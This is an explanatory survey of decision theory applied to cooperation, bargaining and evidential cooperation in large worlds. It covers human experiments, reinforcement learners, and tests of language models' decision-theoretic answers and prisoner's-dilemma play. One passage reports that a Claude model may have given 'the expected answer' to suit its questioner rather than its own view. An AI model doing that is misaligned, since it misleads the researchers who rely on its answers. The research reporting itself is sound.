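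A common proposal is to make a fair demand and to reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this guarantees agreement only if either nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining use the same decision procedure, so that each can assume the others will make a fair demand if it does, or rivals will choose their policies in response to the agent's own. But an agent with a fixed policy is deliberately not responding to its rival, and the rival may have decided to do the same.

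Two agents can follow the same decision theory, such as FDT, and still use different procedures. They might describe the problem differently, attend to different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and an agent whose past opponents usually gave way has reason to expect the next one to do so.

Suppose an agent in the $100 game is sure it would get $50 if it demanded $50, and is considering demanding $80. The higher demand is better if the rival is more than 62.5 percent likely to settle for $20. An acausal reasoner uses the probability given that it demands $80 itself. If it thinks the rival reasons as it does, this probability will be low, because such a rival would probably be demanding $80 too. An agent that thinks its rival reasons differently doesn't have this reason to demand less.

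Bargainers also have an incentive to commit before their rivals do. An agent that credibly commits to demanding $80 leaves its rival a choice between $20 and nothing. But if both sides commit early, both may end up with nothing. Updateless agents can have the same problem. They may ignore what they learn about a rival's demand, because a policy of giving way would encourage high demands. If both agents do this, DiGiovanni argues, they are playing Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each agent acts on its initial expectations about the other, and these expectations may not match.

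A commenter on the post replies that an agent can have reasons for moderation that don't depend on similarity. It might see from its rival's source code that the rival will refuse a high demand, or have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni answers that an agent committed to a high demand can likewise hope that others will see the commitment and adjust to it, and that if some agents have made such commitments, always insisting on a fair share is risky. DiGiovanni claims only that nobody can count on agreement, and doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, since fewer agents would accept them.

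Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a procedure for two agents that disagree about fairness. Each first proposes the division it considers fair. If they don't agree, each offers outcomes that are worse and worse for itself, and also slightly worse for the other than its first proposal. They eventually meet at a compromise that wastes some of the money but is better than conflict, and neither gains by exaggerating its idea of a fair share.

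DiGiovanni argues that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure if it expects its rival to back down, because a rival that knows the procedure will prevent conflict has less to fear from making a high demand. The rival could promise not to raise its demand, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded if the other side had stayed out, which is hard to do.

### Whether real agents are similar enough

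Agents who want the same outcome may still make choices that are too weakly correlated for acausal reasoning to help. Nate Soares has argued that Newcomb-like problems are common in everyday life because people's faces and manner reveal how they make decisions. For example, someone disposed to betray a friend may look untrustworthy, so the friend acts as a kind of predictor.

DiGiovanni explains this example causally. Seriously considering a betrayal produces the suspicious expression, so a CDT agent has reason not to consider it. And once people know how trustworthy they are, they learn nothing more from the betrayal itself about how they look to others. A commenter objected that no way of influencing one's behaviour is quite the same as being a trustworthy person. DiGiovanni replied that people become trustworthy by forming habits over time, and that those habits affect how others treat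 them.

Spohn and colleagues think correlated choices are common, because people with a shared background constantly predict one another better than chance. This is consistent with DiGiovanni's point. Two coworkers might predict each other well because they have the same training and political views. But each already knows their own training and views, so their own choice may add little to their prediction of what the other will do.

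A player in the letter game might also expect that the others will probably follow the argument for C, and so decide to play D. If nobody else would think of that, playing D is no evidence about what the others will do, and the player gains $5. But Hofstadter chose all 20 players for their skill in problems like this one, so others will probably notice the same opportunity, and one player's taking it is evidence that they will too. DiGiovanni makes a related point about bargaining. If an agent can make its reasoning independent of its rival's, it has an incentive to do so when it is confident that the rival will give way.

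In larger groups, the required correlation is smaller but harder to judge. In a game with 1,000 players, a difference of 0.25 points is enough. An EDT agent doesn't have to know the exact figure, because it can average over its uncertainty. If it thinks a difference of one point and no difference are equally likely, the average is half a point, and it should play C. But if a negative difference of one point seems as likely as a positive one, the two cancel out, as the possible allies and evil twins did in the wager, and it should play D. With a threshold this low, the choice may depend on slight differences between estimates that the agent has no good way to check.

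## How people and trained AI systems choose in these problems

An acausal reasoner has to forecast how other agents choose, and researchers can study that directly. Surveys and experiments can show which decision theory best describes a group of choosers and how well one member's choice predicts another's, but not which theory is right, because a causal theorist can accept that many people one-box and still think they are mistaken. People and AI systems may also endorse one theory when asked and follow another when choosing.

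### Hofstadter's original mailing

The letter game is a simplified version of one that Hofstadter played with 20 friends in 1983. Hofstadter (1985) reprints the letter and the results in *Metamagical Themas*. In the original, each friend's C or D counted as a move in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other 19, and *Scientific American* paid the winnings:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
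|---|---|---|
| Friend plays C | $3 | $0 |
| Friend plays D | $5 | $1 |

Each player would get $57 if all played C and $19 if all played D. In the later version, playing D earns a player $5 more than playing C, whatever the others do. In the original, it earns $19 more, plus $1 for each other player who chooses C.

These payoffs make cooperation much harder to justify. EDT recommends C only if

57 × p_C > 19 + 76 × p_D

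so p_C has to be at least 33 percentage points higher than p_D, compared with 13 in the later version. If p_D is 50 percent or more, no correlation is strong enough. Adding players doesn't help either, because each new player brings another dilemma with the same payoffs. A player who relies on Laplace's rule, and so expects two-thirds of the others to match their own choice, should expect $38 from C and about $44 from D, so the rule no longer supports C.

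Fourteen friends played D and got $43 each, while six played C and got $15 each. Hofstadter had expected most of them to play C, because he thought that reasoning would lead all rational players to the same letter and that everyone does better if the letter is C.

None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes gave this argument. The philosopher Dan Dennett would rather be cheated than cheat, and Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice but defected, reasoning that it couldn't affect what anybody else did. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's view. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that this was typical and forecast six or seven cooperators. The forecast was accurate, but Buresh applied it to both C and D, as a CDT agent would, and defected.

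We can learn little from the results about how correlated the friends' choices were. If 20 people each had an independent 30 percent chance of playing C, six cooperators would be the most likely outcome. Hofstadter also later wished he had stressed in the letter that all the players were rational.

### Experiments and surveys with people

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) studied prisoner's dilemmas in which people sometimes knew the other player's move before choosing. Many defected when they knew the move, whether the other player had defected or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would choose an act whichever way a fact turned out should also choose it without knowing the fact. Shafir and Tversky argue that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility,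 and they explain choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

An evidential reasoner could behave this way without any such failure. While the other player's move is unknown, cooperating may be evidence that a similar player cooperates. Once the move is known, cooperating only costs money, as one-boxing does when both boxes are transparent. The experiment is evidence against CDT as a description of these people if they cared only about their own winnings, but it doesn't show that they followed EDT. Varying how similar the other player seemed would help separate the explanations, because someone who merely fails to think through the cases has no obvious reason to respond to similarity.

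In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39 percent of professional philosophers favoured two-boxing, more than favoured one-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues cite an earlier survey as evidence that CDT has more adherents than EDT. But the choice of boxes is only a rough guide to someone's theory. Ellery Eells, for example, defended EDT and thought it recommended taking both boxes.

Other groups lean towards one-boxing. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 users of the forum LessWrong, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* considers whether the forum's users are more inclined to hedge between decision theories, which favours one-boxing at the usual stakes. The post describes its own poll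 as a weak test of this idea.

MacAskill and colleagues have more direct evidence from a study they ran with other researchers, in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT. They take this as some support for hedging between the theories. But someone who follows only EDT and isn't sure how accurate the predictor is would show the same tendency, because the accuracy needed to justify one-boxing rises with the size of the sure prize.

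### What trial-and-error learners settle on

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the sure prize is 5 and the uncertain prize is 10. The predictor knows how likely the learner is to one-box but can't foresee any particular choice. If the learner one-boxes with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. The average rewards are then:

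- One-boxing: 10x
- Two-boxing: 10x + 5
- The learner's overall average: 5 + 5x

A learner that always one-boxed would get 10 each time. But however often it one-boxes, the learner finds that two-boxing gets it 5 more, so it two-boxes more and more often. If it settles on a policy, it ends up always two-boxing and getting 5 each time.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy is ratifiable. The predictor can't foresee individual choices, so the learner's experiments act like the randomised trial needed to estimate the values CDT uses, and its behaviour matches CDT. If the predictor could foresee each choice with 99 percent accuracy, the same learner would observe that one-boxing usually pays more and would learn to one-box, as EDT recommends.

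Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, when fleeing carries no penalty, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner can't adopt this policy because it takes the action that looks best almost every time and experiments only occasionally. Learners that stop experimenting are a separate exception, and the theorem doesn't rule out that they keep one-boxing, because they no longer collect the evidence that two-boxing pays more.

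Bell and colleagues expect milder versions of these problems in practice. A self-driving car might learn that careful driving works well, but other drivers may cut in front of cars of this type more often once they know the cars are careful. The outcome then depends on the car's general policy as well as on what it does at a particular moment.

### Training a language model against its own copies

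If a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, its ratifiable policies are exactly those that would form a Nash equilibrium if both players used them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is defection. The 2026 research note tests whether this pressure toward defection also changes a large language model's statements about decision theory.

The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on 32 descriptions of prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. For each description, the model produced 16 answers. The training procedure scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

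Suppose eight of the 16 answers choose cooperation. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector averages about 1.07. The procedure therefore reinforces defection, even though a group of 16 cooperators would average 1 and a group of 16 defectors would average 0. Comparing answers within a group holds the other answers fixed, much as CDT does.

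After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about what an agent should do, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The effect depended on wording. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, the model answered yes in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training. The experiment used a simple setting chosen to make the effect easy to detect, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

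Meulemans and colleagues describe self-predicting agents that could preserve cooperation. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use it only as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewards what worked in the past. A self-predicting agent would instead keep using its predictions when it chooses. Meulemans and colleagues' proofs concern idealised learners, not language models.

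### What language models say about decision theory

The 130 questions come from a set that Oesterheld and co-authors published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the set also contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. In the earliest results, models that did better on those 407 questions also tended to agree more with EDT on the other 130.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Letting a model do more computation before answering raised both its accuracy and its agreement with EDT. Anthropic also mentions an argument that reinforcement learning might push models towards CDT. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily on such models, so if ordinary training has this effect, something else seems to outweigh it.

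The models may be closer to FDT than to EDT, since the two theories agree on most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| Mythos 5's conclusion | Answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | The FDT and EDT option every time |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | The FDT option 10 times |

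The second row is the informative one, but it contains only 12 answers and relies on the model's own judgement of what FDT recommends. In one answer, Mythos 5 identified the problem as XOR blackmail from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, noted that they favour refusing, and gave refusal as "the expected answer". Such an answer may reflect what the questioner seems to want, and the model may choose differently when it faces a real blackmailer.

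FDT doesn't explain every departure from EDT. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT, and judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them. In one of the 13, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. Both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking there, so this answer looks more like a mistake than a sign that the model was following a rival theory.

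### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Each model answered ten times at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

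| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and is complete by a similarity of 60 to 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent when similarity is 80 percent, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Varies at every level, with a slow rise |

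The six models in the first row choose roughly as EDT recommends for an agent that treats the score as the strength of a correlation. Their written reasoning is also consistent with EDT. They often cite the player's own payoff and, at high similarity, the idea that similar players will choose alike, but they seldom cite the total payoff of both players. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and use the dominance argument, even at 100 percent similarity.

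Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour with a new kind of equilibrium. A player who considers switching from a shared strategy expects the other player to make the same switch with probability b, and otherwise to stay put. The shared strategy is stable if no switch has a higher expected payoff. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players choose whatever is best for them if they both act alike. With Hofstadter's payoffs, mutual cooperation pays $3 and switching to defection pays an average of 5 − 4b dollars, so cooperation is stable when b is at least one half. Mutual defection is stable only when b is at most one third.

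Models that are better at reasoning don't necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested seven families of language models in public goods games, where the whole group shares the benefits of each contribution equally. Models built for extended reasoning often failed to sustain cooperation, while more traditional models did better. This is compatible with the finding that more capable models favour EDT, since EDT also recommends keeping one's money when one's choice is weak evidence about the others' choices. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

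Further tests based the similarity score on the models' answers to existing question sets, on subjects ranging from moral dilemmas to science. The choice of subject barely affected cooperation. Some Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models often cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. EDT justifies these responses only if the score, or the fact that someone calculated one, is evidence that the players' choices in this game are correlated.

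When the models instead judged similarity by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated it high and cooperated more reliably. That rating could be accurate for models trained on similar data. But a model that cooperates whenever it sees a high score is easy to exploit, because a rival can arrange for it to see one and then defect.

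## Cooperation with distant agents who cannot be contacted

If similarity alone can make one agent's choice evidence about another's, the two agents don't have to meet or even know of each other. In 2017 Oesterheld argued that this gives us a reason to serve the values of agents in parts of the universe that no signal from Earth will ever reach, because doing so is evidence that agents there who reason similarly will serve ours. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), and researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

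Imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. With some effort they could reduce it by one more unit. With the same effort they could create 100 units of value for distant agents who care about art and science wherever these exist. One of those agents may live in a world that is full of art but also full of suffering that would be easy to prevent. If each works for the other's values, both get more of what they want. But neither can see what the other does, so each would do better still by accepting the help and giving none. The argument for cooperating rests on four premises:

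1. The universe contains many agents beyond our reach who reason about such choices in a similar way.
2. Our choice is evidence about theirs.
3. The agents care about what happens in places they cannot affect.
4. Their values differ, and they can often help one another's values at a low cost to their own.

The players in Hofstadter's letter game don't satisfy the third premise, because someone who wants only money in their own bank account gains nothing from a stranger's generosity in another galaxy.

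### The evidence for a large universe

Astronomers can observe only a limited region of space, and they have found no other civilisations there. Oesterheld relies on theories that imply much more exists beyond that region. The simplest is that space is infinite and contains matter throughout, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the most popular cosmological model at the time. Eternal inflation implies that there are many separate universes, which may differ in their physical constants. In cyclic models, the universe repeatedly expands and contracts, so civilisations could exist in different cycles. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches. Informal polls have found that between 10 and 50 percent of physicists accept this interpretation.

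If any one of these theories is true, the agents that ECL requires could exist. The evidence for them is indirect, since nobody can observe the other regions. A large but finite universe may not contain enough similar agents, because their number would depend on how rare intelligent life is.

Oesterheld adds that a credence of 50 percent in a large universe would be enough, because our choices matter far more if many others are correlated with them. This argument resembles the evidentialist's wager. It doesn't work for every set of values, because someone who cares about average welfare has more influence in a small universe.

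If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, even a CDT agent would have some reason to cooperate. A commitment made now would affect all the near-copies of the agent that will exist in branches that have not yet split off. It would not affect agents who are already out of reach.

### The correlation at which helping pays

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* begins with two agents, Alice and Bob, who can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Let c be how much Alice's paying raises the probability that Bob pays. If Alice reasons evidentially, paying is worth 3c − 1 dollars to her, so she pays if c is more than one third. If c is 0.5, for example, she expects to gain $0.50. In general, c has to exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit of being helped.

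Suppose instead that Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Their options no longer match, so it is less clear what Alice can infer about Bob's choice from her own. Finnveden suggests that the agents still share a more abstract choice of whether to follow a certain procedure. Under this procedure, each agent looks for a deal that everyone following the procedure would expect to gain from, then carries out their own part.

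If following the procedure makes the other agent 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, Alice gains if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob gains if he sends less than $2.50. Finnveden proposes about $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about $0.17.

A general condition covers all such cases, provided that one side can scale its contribution up or down. Let c_AB be Alice's estimate of how much her joining a deal raises the probability that Bob joins, and let c_BA be Bob's estimate of the reverse. Alice gives up l_A to provide Bob with g_B, and Bob gives up l_B to provide Alice with g_A. Some deal benefits both when

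c_AB × c_BA × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25. The formula doesn't require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, so it also applies to agents who value entirely different things.

### Many agents on each side

In Finnveden's next case, Alice wants only paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants only staples and can make either item for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, and Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each thinks that joining a deal makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to join, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6 = 0.06, and no deal benefits both.

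Now suppose that the universe contains vast and equal numbers of agents like Alice and agents like Bob. If Alice joins, each agent of Bob's kind is 10 points more likely to join and each agent of her own kind is 20 points more likely. The paperclip she gives up herself hardly matters. Nearly all the cost comes from the evidence that others of her kind will give up paperclips too. If each agent of her kind gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each agent of Bob's kind gives up k staples to make k paperclips, then:

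- Alice's side gains if 0.1 × k > 0.2 × 1, so k must be more than 2.
- Bob's side gains if 0.1 × 6 > 0.2 × k, so k must be less than 3.

A deal is now possible, although Alice's choice is no stronger evidence about Bob's than before. The condition has become

(c_AB / c_AA) × (c_BA / c_BB) × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1

where c_AA and c_BB measure how much an agent's choice reveals about others who share its values. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 6 = 1.5. Halving all four correlations would change nothing, because only the ratios count. If an agent's choice says as much about agents with other values as about those with its own, a deal is possible whenever helping creates more value than it costs. If it says only a tenth as much, and the two sides are otherwise alike, each must be able to provide more than ten times what it gives up.

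If the two sides agree about how many agents are on each side, those numbers cancel out of the condition, because the smaller side can contribute more per agent. But they may disagree. An agent's own existence is some evidence that agents like it are common, so each side may reasonably think it is the larger. If each believes it outnumbers the other by two to one, Alice's side needs k to be more than 4 and Bob's side needs it to be less than 1.5, so no value of k allows a deal.

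### Treutlein's bargaining model

When several deals would benefit everyone, each agent has to guess which one the others will settle on. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem. The model specifies which outcomes the agents could achieve together and what each would get without a compromise (the disagreement point). Agents in ECL don't actually bargain, but Treutlein hopes that similar reasoners would converge on a solution with simple and plausible properties.

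In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns for each spender separately, so z units from either of them are worth √(2z) to him. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Both can do better if each spends some units on the other's values, because Bob's last few units achieve little for him and the first few from Alice would achieve a lot.

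The efficient outcomes are those in which both spend the same amount, x, on Bob's values. Alice then gets 15 − 2x and Bob gets 2√(2x). Both gain if x is between 1.25 and 2.5, but they disagree about where in that range it should be:

| | x | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice takes the whole gain | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Bob takes the whole gain | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |
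| Maximise the sum of the two utilities | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Maximise the product of the two gains | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Oesterheld proposed that all the cooperating agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein confirms that an efficient outcome requires the agents to maximise a common sum, but the weights determine who benefits. With equal weights, Bob ends up with less than he would have had alone. Rescaling the utilities first, for instance so that they have the same variance, can also leave someone worse off. Treutlein therefore prefers the Nash bargaining solution, shown in the last row, which maximises the product of the agents' gains.

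That solution guarantees that both sides gain, but people could still dispute its fairness. Alice has twice Bob's resources, which affects the solution only by changing what the two can achieve together and what each would get alone. Some might think the richer party should contribute more, or that whoever contributes more should get more back. Unequal numbers raise a similar problem. If two agents share Alice's values, we could count them as one bargainer or two. Counting them as two puts Alice's gain into the product twice, which moves the solution in her favour.

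Uncertainty about other agents' values also shrinks the gains. Suppose that two value systems have equal resources and that spending on either has square-root returns. Agents on each side have the same credence that any given distant agent belongs to the other side. The best symmetric deal then depends heavily on this credence:

| Credence that a distant agent has the other values | Share each side spends on the other's values | Expected gain from the deal |
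|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". As the credence falls, each side gives less and expects fewer agents to be giving to it. The gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic, because the first units spent on a neglected value then achieve even more.

A further difficulty is that some agents may do better by leaving the general compromise and forming a smaller one. In an example of Finnveden's, two agents each have a button. Pressing it costs the presser and a third agent $1 each and gives the other button owner $3. If both press, each gains $2 and the third agent loses $2. The third agent would prefer that nobody cooperated, and the other two have no reason to include it on terms it would accept. Treutlein shows that if the agents outside a smaller group go back to pursuing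 their own values, there may be no compromise that improves on everyone's disagreement point and also gives no group a reason to leave.

### Whom to help and what to find out

Two agents' choices need not be equally strong evidence about each other. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers three agents who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice raises the probability that Bob makes the corresponding choice by 50 percentage points, but it is no evidence about Carol's choice, perhaps because Alice has already learned something about what Carol did. Bob's choice is evidence about Carol's in the same way, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's.

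Alice should send money to Carol, even though Carol's choice doesn't depend on hers. Alice wants Bob to send money to her, and Bob sees her choice as evidence about his own. The corresponding act for Alice is to send money to Carol, whose choice is evidence about Alice's. Sending it has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. An EDT agent therefore helps agents who see its choice as depending on theirs.

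An EDT agent can use the same reasoning to decide what information to buy. Suppose each of the three connections is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and checking any one of them costs $0.10. The agents first choose a complete policy, including what to check.

- Alice could check whether Bob's choice depends on hers, and pay only if it does. This halves her costs, but Bob's corresponding policy is to check whether Carol's choice depends on his. He would then pay Alice only half as often, and her expected gain falls to $0.15.
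- She could instead check whether her own choice depends on Carol's. Bob's corresponding policy is to check whether his choice depends on Alice's, so he pays in exactly the cases where her policy makes a difference. Her expected gain rises to $0.90.

Finnveden also asks what an EDT agent would want from a successor it builds. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game in which paying $1 gives the other side $10. They can choose a program that never pays or one that reasons evidentially, and two evidential programs would almost certainly choose alike. But Alice's choice of program is no evidence about Bob's, so she picks the one that never pays, which saves her $1 whatever Bob has picked. EDT agents want their successors to cooperate with agents whose choices were correlated with the original agent's, just as a CDT agent that rewrites itself keeps only the dependences it can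 still affect.

### Acausal trade and threats

Agents in acausal trade cooperate because they predict each other, whereas those in ECL do so because they reason alike. *Acausal trade*, a page on LessWrong, describes two agents who benefit by each working out what the other wants and doing it, though neither can affect the other. For example, Alice might make staples and Bob might make paperclips, each only if they predict that the other will reciprocate.

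Alice has to predict Bob, who is trying to predict Alice, and this can lead to an endless loop. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result that some programs with access to each other's code can escape the loop by proving facts about each other. But an agent needs a detailed model of its partner to trade by predicting it, so Oesterheld and Treutlein expect that only superhuman AI systems could do so. An agent that relies on its similarity to other agents doesn't need to check what a particular partner does. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL), a list of objections and replies, adds that racing to commit first seems to make little sense in ECL.

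Treutlein doubts that there is a principled distinction between the two. An agent that is similar but not identical to another must work out what the other would choose while the other does the same. What each concludes may depend on how the other has committed itself to respond. If so, the bargaining failures that DiGiovanni describes could also affect ECL.

Agents that predict one another can also threaten one another. An agent could commit to damaging what another values unless the other complies, and rely on the other to discover this by simulating it. Suppose two agents could share $10 by cooperating and would get $2 each otherwise. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them $5. Now suppose the first agent commits to giving up $1 to cost the second $11 if they fail to agree. Without a deal they would get $1 and −$9, so the same solution now gives the first agent all $10 and the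 second nothing, which is less than the $2 the second would have had if neither had considered a deal. Treutlein proves that agents can end up worse off in this way when they strategically choose their disagreement points, the payoffs they would get without a deal.

FDT recommends a policy of refusing blackmailers, which gives others less reason to make threats. But a threatening agent may predict wrongly or commit to its threat without making a prediction, and the harm could then be very large.

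In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), as Oesterheld describes it, agents don't respond to predictions of one another, so it is not obvious how threats could work. Treutlein agrees that coercion should not matter in ECL but leaves the question partly open. If hypothetical bargaining helps predict what similar agents will do, the threats available to each bargainer might affect the result.

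### Whether the correlations favour other values

One objection to ECL is that hardly any distant agents reason as we do. Oesterheld replies that the large number of distant agents makes up for this, as it does in the wager. If, given that we cooperate, each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

Oesterheld also argues that agents who choose the opposite way are unlikely to cancel this out, because the members of a large group cannot all be opposites of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C choose alike. In a large group, correlations can therefore all be perfectly positive, but on average they can be only very weakly negative. This limit applies to the average across pairs, so a particular agent might still be an exception.

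Under Finnveden's condition, the number of agents alone doesn't determine whether we should cooperate. If most of the ten million share our values, our cooperating is mainly evidence that agents with our own values will make sacrifices. DiGiovanni's suspicion that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values is therefore the more serious objection. It leads DiGiovanni to doubt that ECL should guide the decisions of humans, early AI systems, or probably even advanced superintelligences.

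Jim Buhler's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* explains how such a pattern could arise. Buhler accepts ECL in theory but thinks that correlations between decisions are fragile, because someone's conclusion could change with their mood or with who presents an argument to them. If two agents' decisions match despite this, the agents probably have similar genes, upbringing or experiences, which also shape what people value. A person's decisions after lunch are more likely to match their own decisions before lunch than those of an alien who merely accepts the same decision theory.

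Oesterheld answers that an agent can combine EDT with any values, so agents with different values can still reason alike about whether to cooperate. Finnveden's procedure is meant to make that shared choice abstract enough to apply to everyone. Correlation across values is therefore possible, but agents who share our values can also accept the same decision theory and follow the same procedure, and they may resemble us in other ways. Finnveden expects the product of the two correlation ratios to be below 1 in all reasonable situations. If so, cooperation requires chances to help other values at a large enough advantage, and nobody has estimated how large it must be.

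### Acting without knowing distant values

Even if the correlations are strong enough for cooperation, we would also need to know what distant agents want. Buhler argues that predicting the values of the particular agents whose decisions match ours would require extremely accurate simulations of how they developed. These would use more resources than the cooperation could gain us, and acting on inaccurate simulations would probably mean making sacrifices for nothing.

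Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, since people on Earth disagree about what matters. Facts about biological and cultural evolution may provide weak evidence about which values are widespread. Some policies would also help many value systems at once. Oesterheld recommends promoting moral reflection, pluralism and ordinary cooperation, and ensuring that our more capable descendants, including AI systems, reason well about these questions. This reply is weaker against Buhler's claim that the agents whose choices match ours are not a representative sample. If Buhler is right, learning which values are common in the universe might not tell us what those agents want.

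*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), proposes simple rules instead of detailed predictions. One is to help other value systems when this achieves a lot and sacrifices little, and to avoid harming them for small gains. But people may choose rules that suit their own position. Supporters of popular values might decide to fund whatever most value systems favour, while supporters of rare values might decide to protect minorities. Each group would wrongly expect the other to adopt its rule, even though its reasons for choosing that rule don't apply to the other group. The post calls this "superrationalizing".

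We also can't infer from the universe's size whether our policy does more good than harm. Suppose we think a policy's net effect per agent who adopts it could be anywhere from a loss of one unit to a gain of two, and we have no basis for weighing these possibilities. If a million agents adopt it, including us, the range becomes a loss of one million to a gain of two million. Philosophers call this sort of uncertainty cluelessness. It also affects ordinary attempts to improve the distant future, but ECL adds uncertainty about who the other agents are, what they value and how they respond.

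Few people work on these problems. Most of the literature is reports and blog posts from 2017, 2018 and 2023. The 2023 work includes Finnveden's posts and Treutlein's revised version of a report first written in 2018. CLR and its predecessor did some of the research, but CLR's *Overview* of the subject says that ECL is not currently a CLR research priority.
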